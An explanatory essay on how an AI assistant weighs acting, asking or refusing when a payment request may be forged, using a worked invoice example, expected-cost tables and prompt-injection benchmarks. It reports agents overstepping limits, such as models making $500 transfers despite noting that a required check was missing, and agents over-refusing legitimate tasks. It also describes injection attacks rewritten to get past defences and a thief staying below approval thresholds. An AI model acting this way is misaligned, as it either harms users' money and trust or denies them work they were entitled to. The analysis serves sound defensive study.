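| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell whether the code is old or new, so they should allow it only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. So it can be better not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

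But if the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could choose correctly every time and the average would be 2. Dana's assistant should likewise tell her what it knows. If it only asks "Pay Lee's invoice?", she doesn't learn that the account is new, which is the main reason to doubt the request. Garber and colleagues caution that partial communication doesn't always have this effect and can even make the assistant defer less in the best joint strategy.

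These models also assume that asking has no downside and that only one person is involved, so there is never any doubt about whose decision the machine is receiving. Neither assumption fits Dana's case. Deferring helps her assistant only if the answer really comes from her. Asking Lee whether Dana approved would add almost no evidence, since a thief would also say yes.

### Doing part of the job

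The assistant can often do something useful while it waits. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. For Lee's invoice, the assistant could draft a reply saying that it is checking the bank details, and fully prepare the payment without sending it.

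Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, a guide for developers, lists payments, deletions and messages to outsiders among the operations that need human oversight. Software can pause at these steps and let the agent do the rest alone. Dana then has only one decision to make, and Lee gets his money sooner if she agrees, though she is no less likely to approve a payment by mistake.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, teaches that an approval should cover one exact effect in one exact state, never a general goal. Software should recheck the conditions before acting and record what it did. If Dana approves a staged payment of $10,000 to one account and somebody then edits the invoice, her approval shouldn't carry over to the new version.

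The assistant could also notify Dana that the payment will go out tomorrow unless she cancels it. The table compares this with the other options, assuming that she would miss the notice 10% of the time.

| Choice | Cost if genuine | Cost if false | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | $0 | $10,000 | $2,462 |
| Pay tomorrow unless Dana cancels | $10 | $1,000 on average | $254 |
| Refuse | $100 | $0 | $75 |
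| Stage the payment and ask; she replies in two days | $25 | $5 | $20 |

Notifying her is much better than paying immediately, but worse than refusing. To be better than refusing, the notice would have to work more than 97% of the time, which seems unlikely while she is travelling. The assistant should therefore take silence as a "no" for this payment. For the calendar note, it can add the call and tell her afterwards, because she can easily delete it.

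### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that better reasoning can't remove every mistake when an honest request and an attack look exactly the same to the assistant. For example, Dana may have approved the payment by phone and Lee may have quoted her accurately, or a thief using Lee's account may have sent the same message without Dana's approval. The assistant can't check anything that would show which of these happened.

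The proof has four steps:

1. The assistant's observation, o, contains everything it has when it decides, including its memory and the results of any checks. By assumption, o is the same in both situations.
2. The assistant's policy gives a probability, p, of paying when it observes o. The policy can depend only on what the assistant observes, so p is also the same in both.
3. If the thief wrote the message, the probability of a wrongful action is p. If Dana approved the payment, the probability of a wrongful refusal is 1 − p.
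4. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or more.

An assistant that sees this same message from the honest Lee and from the thief will pay both at the same rate. If it pays 10% of the time, it will fail the honest Lee 90% of the time. More intelligence won't help unless it leads the assistant to look for new evidence. A careful human clerk with the same information would face the same limit.

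The best p depends on how likely each situation is and how bad each mistake is, so the theorem alone doesn't determine it. The expected loss is qpA + (1 − q)(1 − p)R, which is linear in p. The best p is therefore 0 or 1, and deciding at random whether to make Lee's payment has a higher expected loss than the better of those two choices. The exception is at the threshold, where every p has the same expected loss.

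*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* proves a narrower result than its title might suggest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that such a pair exists in every deployment. They expect this kind of ambiguity to become more common as agents work more independently, but the theorem can't show how often it occurs. The theorem also assumes that somebody has settled which actions are appropriate.

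Verification can make the two situations in a pair look different, so that the theorem no longer applies to them. The assistant could phone Dana and see whether she answers correctly, check a signature, or search her sent mail. The researchers reply that each method covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent new ones without limit. That is true, but an assistant needs to verify only the claims on which a high-stakes action depends, and for payments that list may be fairly short.

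### Acts that need consent

Comparing expected costs puts Lee's loss and Dana's money on the same scale. Suppose nobody can reach Dana, and Lee's business will fail without the payment, so a wrongful refusal would cost $40,000. The threshold then rises to 80%, and paying has the lower expected cost despite the 24.6% chance that Dana never agreed. Many people would object that Lee's need doesn't entitle the assistant to spend her money. The same objection applies to signing a contract in her name or releasing her medical records.

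English banking law supports this objection. Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), if a customer's agent tells a bank to make a payment and the bank has reasonable grounds to believe the agent is defrauding the customer, it must check that the customer authorised the payment. If it pays without checking and the customer hadn't agreed, it breaches its duty and can't take the money from the customer's account, even if the odds favoured paying.

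Refusing can also be a breach of duty. Fraudsters tricked Fiona Philipp into sending £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each of the two transfers, and she confirmed both. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse, because the instructions were clearly hers and a bank isn't responsible for judging whether its customer's payments are wise. Phoning her established that the requests were hers, but it couldn't protect her from a fraud she believed.

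A defender of expected cost could reply that acting without consent is itself a harm and should be included in A. But a large enough R would still outweigh any finite A. If A were infinite, the assistant could never act on a request, since no evidence makes it completely certain who sent one.

A better reply is that a rule about consent also needs a standard of evidence. The bank may generally rely on an agent's apparent authority until it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. An assistant could similarly require a fixed level of confidence that Dana has consented before it spends her money, however great Lee's need is. It could then use expected cost to choose among the remaining options, such as asking, waiting or drafting a reply. This concedes much of the objection, and I think it should, because expected cost is a poor way to decide whether someone's consent is necessary.

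### Many small requests

Another objection is that a thief who knows the threshold can stay below it. Suppose the assistant asks Dana only when the expected loss from a payment is more than the $5 cost of a question. If each request has a 24.6% chance of being false, the assistant will pay up to about $20 without asking. A thief could then take $10,000 in 500 payments of $20.

*Five safe actions can create a forbidden world*, a forum post about controlling AI agents, describes the general problem that actions allowed individually can together break a rule. For example, three small payments may each be allowed but together exceed a daily budget. The post proposes that software judge each action in light of everything that has already happened.

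If the first of the 500 requests is from a thief, the others almost certainly are too, so the risks aren't independent. The assistant therefore has about a 24.6% chance of losing the whole $10,000, just as it did with one large payment. It should ask Dana once the total passes about $20, and a single question about the whole series need not be much more trouble than a question about one payment.

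The assistant should keep this total for Dana's whole account, not just for each sender, since a thief can write under many names. This still wouldn't stop someone from taking $20 from each of 500 people with separate assistants. Only a company that can see many of those payments, such as the payment service, could detect the pattern.

Random checks would also make the threshold harder to exploit. If the assistant confirmed one in ten small payments with Dana, chosen at random, a thief who made 50 requests would have only about a 0.5% chance of avoiding every check. At $5 per question, the checks would cost an average of 50 cents per payment.

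## What have wrongful refusals and wrongful actions been found to cost?

Every dollar figure in Dana's case so far has been a guess. Researchers have measured how often AI agents make each kind of mistake, and figures from banking and policing give some idea of what similar mistakes cost people. But hardly anyone counts both kinds together, and figures for wrongful refusals are much harder to find.

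### Useful work and resistance to attack

One benchmark that does count both is *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. As *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains, the tasks cover banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack, and each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's. The agent starts on the user's task, say paying a bill, and on the way reads a planted instruction to do the attacker's. Software then checks the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated accounts. This produces three scores:

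- benign utility, the share of users' tasks the agent completes when there is no attack;
- utility under attack, the same share when there is one;
- attack success rate, the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

An agent that refused everything would resist every attack but score zero on the other two. When a developer adds a defence, the attack success rate measures the wrongful actions that remain, and the fall in benign utility is a rough measure of the wrongful refusals. (It's only rough because a defence can also make an agent fail at a task it tried to do.)

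A defence can lose more work than another and still be less secure. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. PIGuard, a program that filters what the agent reads, stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks but cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half. When another model rewrote the attacks to get past it, 28% succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, let through only 7.7% of the rewritten attacks and lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points.

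For newer models, a defence may prevent few attacks while greatly reducing how many tasks they complete. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for only 0.3% of the standard attacks with no defence. DRIFT, which ties the agent to a plan based on the user's request, could therefore have prevented very few of them, but it cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, a loss of about a third.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was open-ended. With no defence, 87.5% of the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when the action depended on the material, for example when the user asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list. For more specific requests, 43% to 64% succeeded. Dana's instruction to deal with routine mail is one of the open-ended ones.

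*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that strict limits on delegated authority reduced the AgentDojo utility of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Utility fell by 13.9 points when the software denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of them, so asking for approval recovered more than a third of the loss. On a small model, Penman's mark for untrusted text cut attack success from 12.8% to zero with almost no loss of ordinary work, though those attacks weren't adapted to the mark.

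The most recent frontier models resist most attacks with little help from other safeguards. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user, and an average of 0.09% succeeded without it. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic review. Anthropic gives no figures for ordinary tasks lost in the tests, so the results cover wrongful actions but not wrongful refusals.

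### When outside instructions are useful

AgentDojo probably understates how much caution reduces an agent's usefulness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo's material contains few helpful instructions, so a defence can ignore every outside instruction and still do well. Real web pages contain many useful instructions, such as to log in before checking out. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following at least one such instruction. These are the results for GPT-4o.

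| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL, which writes its whole program before reading any untrusted content, completed none of the tasks. Meta SecAlign, a model with security training, had the best result. It completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of the attacks on it succeeded.

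The agents in this test often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which lowered their scores. Li and colleagues therefore told them to complete every task without asking. That makes the defences easier to compare, but asking is often the best response to a doubtful request. If the agents had been free to ask, some of the attacks might have failed, and some of the defences might have left fewer legitimate tasks unfinished.

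### Stopping too seldom and asking too much

Agents also misjudge when to stop even when nobody is attacking them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in only one detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a file is the approved 2024 draft before writing a briefing from it. In the version where it should stop, the file is marked 2024 but the register of approved reports lists 2025.

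| Model | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Got both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have practically the same overall score but would be very different assistants. Gemini 3.1 Pro would more often act when it should have stopped, and Claude Opus 4.7 would more often leave proper work undone. Not all of that undone work is refusal, since agents also get lost in long tasks, so the average wrongful refusal rate here is at most about 19%. (Muses-Bench, which records who was entitled to ask, measures wrongful refusals more directly.)

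These models were not more careful when their actions would change something, although an assistant that weighed the consequences would be. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required check was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

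Asking helps only if the agent asks about the right thing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 coding and database tasks, each with several gaps that the agent could fill only by asking a simulated colleague. Depending on the model and the kind of task, 26% to 57% of the agents' questions were about a real gap, and the agents resolved 14% to 61% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. The simulated colleague treated any question that wasn't about one of the gaps as irrelevant, though a real colleague might have found some of those questions reasonable.

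Counting questions treats a useful one and a useless one alike. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, instead give each question a cost of

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is how easy the question is to read, out of 20, and v is how valuable the answer should be, out of 10. If Dana's assistant asked her for an invoice number that was already in her inbox, the question might score 18 for reading and 1 for value, and would cost 2.0. A perfect question would cost 1.

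In tests of eight models with simulated customers, agents limited to between one and three questions took up 36% to 73% less of users' attention and kept 86% to 94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. The limit didn't apply to confirmations that company policy required, so it wouldn't have stopped an assistant from checking new bank details. Agents using a rule adapted from Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method earned slightly less reward than agents with unlimited questions and took up slightly more of users' attention, so that method's good results elsewhere may not carry over to customer service.

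Asking a clarifying question can also make the user less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people six everyday decisions to make with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. People who had been asked questions felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss errors in the part of the decision they had been asked about. If the assistant asks Dana when to pay Lee, she may look less closely at the date it then picks.

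### Why most alarms are false

Developers often run a detector on incoming text and have the agent stop when it raises an alarm. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains an injection, and the detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. Out of 100,000 messages, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

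Of the 1,094 alarms, 999 (about 91%) are false. Catching every injection would hardly change that share, because the false alarms come from messages that contain no injection. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower it to 51%.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. When this one goes off, the chance of an injection rises from 0.1% to 8.7%. That is well above the 1% threshold for Lee's payment, so the assistant should hold the payment, but it should ignore the same alarm about a calendar note.

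Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a classifier in everyday use. The classifier checks the agent's actions, not the messages the agent reads. A quick first stage flags any doubtful action, and a slower second stage reconsiders the flagged actions. The last column below assumes that one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

| Detector | Dangerous actions caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are false |
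|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 99% |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 83% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, while the catch rate comes from only 52 dangerous ones, so it is much less certain.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A classifier could make the same mistake with Lee's message.

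Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long job. If the classifier checks 100 harmless actions and its errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that it will block at least one. In auto mode, the agent then looks for another way to proceed, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Other designs can do far more harm. PromptGuard2 discards a whole document if it finds an injection anywhere in it, and the share of AgentDyn tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 60% to 21% when there were attacks. Those alarms may well have been correct, but discarding the documents also removed information the agent needed.

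The rarity of attacks also affects how to read AgentDojo results, because the benchmark's designers decide how many attacks it includes. *CT0* (2026) reports a test of two guards. The first cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also reduced completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. If one real task in 1,000 were attacked, that guard would lose about 1,700 ordinary tasks for each attack it prevented. If each successful attack cost $10,000, the guard would be worthwhile only if a failed task cost less than about $6. The second guard cut successful attacks to 2 and reduced completed tasks to 22, or about 140 lost tasks per attack prevented at the same attack rate. With only 32 tasks, though, a drop of one could be due to chance.

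### Do people read what they approve?

Asking Dana helps only if she reads the question. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they seem to give some questions more thought than others.

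A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, although they also knew they were being evaluated.

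If Dana approved false requests as readily as these testers approved dangerous commands, asking her about Lee's payment would have an expected cost of about $2,130, compared with $75 for refusing. She would probably do better than the testers on a single question about a $10,000 payment, because they had been answering prompts all session. But if the assistant asked her about every calendar entry, she would learn to do as badly as they did.

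Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. One group, which was asked to approve or block each action, let through 40% of these overreaching actions and wrongly blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

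A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all 7, but people approved 46% of them. This may explain why automatic review did so well in Anthropic's study but not in Yan's, since auto mode blocked the actions it flagged, whereas Yan's model sent them back to a person.

The third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about as a result. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since users don't always object to actions they didn't request. Nearly everyone, for example, let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. No real money or data was at risk in the study.

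Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described approving familiar prompts without reading them and skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do, so even a user who read it carefully couldn't have made an informed decision.

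### Who pays when a bank is fooled

Companies and banks have dealt with forged requests for much longer than AI assistants have. Victims lost $3 billion to business email compromise in 2025, making it the second most costly type of crime in IC3's figures, after investment fraud. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The losses were about 15% of the $20.9 billion SecurityWeek gives for all crimes reported to IC3. The true losses must be higher, because some victims never report or never discover the fraud.

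In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code determines who bears the loss from most fraudulent wire transfers between businesses. The customer bears the loss if it authorised the payment order. If it didn't, the bank must normally refund the money. But the customer bears the loss even from an unauthorised order if it had agreed with the bank on a security procedure for checking orders, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith. The bank must still refund the money if the customer can prove that the thief didn't get in through the customer's staff, systems or information.

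For Dana's company, the rules would usually work out like this.

| What happened | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Dana believes a forged invoice and orders the payment herself | The company |
| A thief steals her login from the company's computer and passes the agreed checks | The company |
| A thief passes the checks with information stolen from the bank | The bank |
| The bank skips an agreed phone call and pays a thief | The bank |

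Whether a procedure is commercially reasonable depends on the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A customer that refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by a weaker one it chose can't then blame the bank for the weakness.

If the company lets its AI assistant order payments and Lee's message deceives the assistant, the bank will probably have received an authorised order through the agreed procedure. Under these rules, the company would then bear the loss, just as it would if Dana had believed the forgery herself.

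Article 4A says much less about wrongful refusals. A bank generally has no duty to accept a payment order unless it has agreed to. Even if it breaks that agreement, it owes compensation for consequences such as a lost contract only if it accepted that liability in writing. A bank that wrongly held up Lee's money would therefore usually owe nothing for the harm to his business.

### Refusals that nobody counts

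Card payments suggest how large the uncounted cost of wrongful refusals could be. The consultancy Javelin Strategy & Research estimated in 2015 that American card issuers were wrongly declining about $118 billion of genuine purchases a year on suspicion of fraud, compared with about $9 billion of actual card fraud. The estimate is old, and the two amounts aren't equivalent, because a fraudulent payment is a loss to somebody, while a shopper whose card is declined can often pay another way. But if only one dollar in 13 of those declined purchases was a real loss, the refusals cost about as much as the fraud.

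Better figures are hard to collect because wrongful refusals are harder to detect than wrongful actions. A cardholder who finds a stranger's purchase on the bill complains to the bank, which then learns that it approved a fraud. A shopper whose genuine purchase is declined may just use another card, and the first bank never learns of its mistake. Likewise, if Dana's assistant turned down a real request and the sender gave up, she might never hear of it unless the assistant regularly gave her a list of the requests it had refused.
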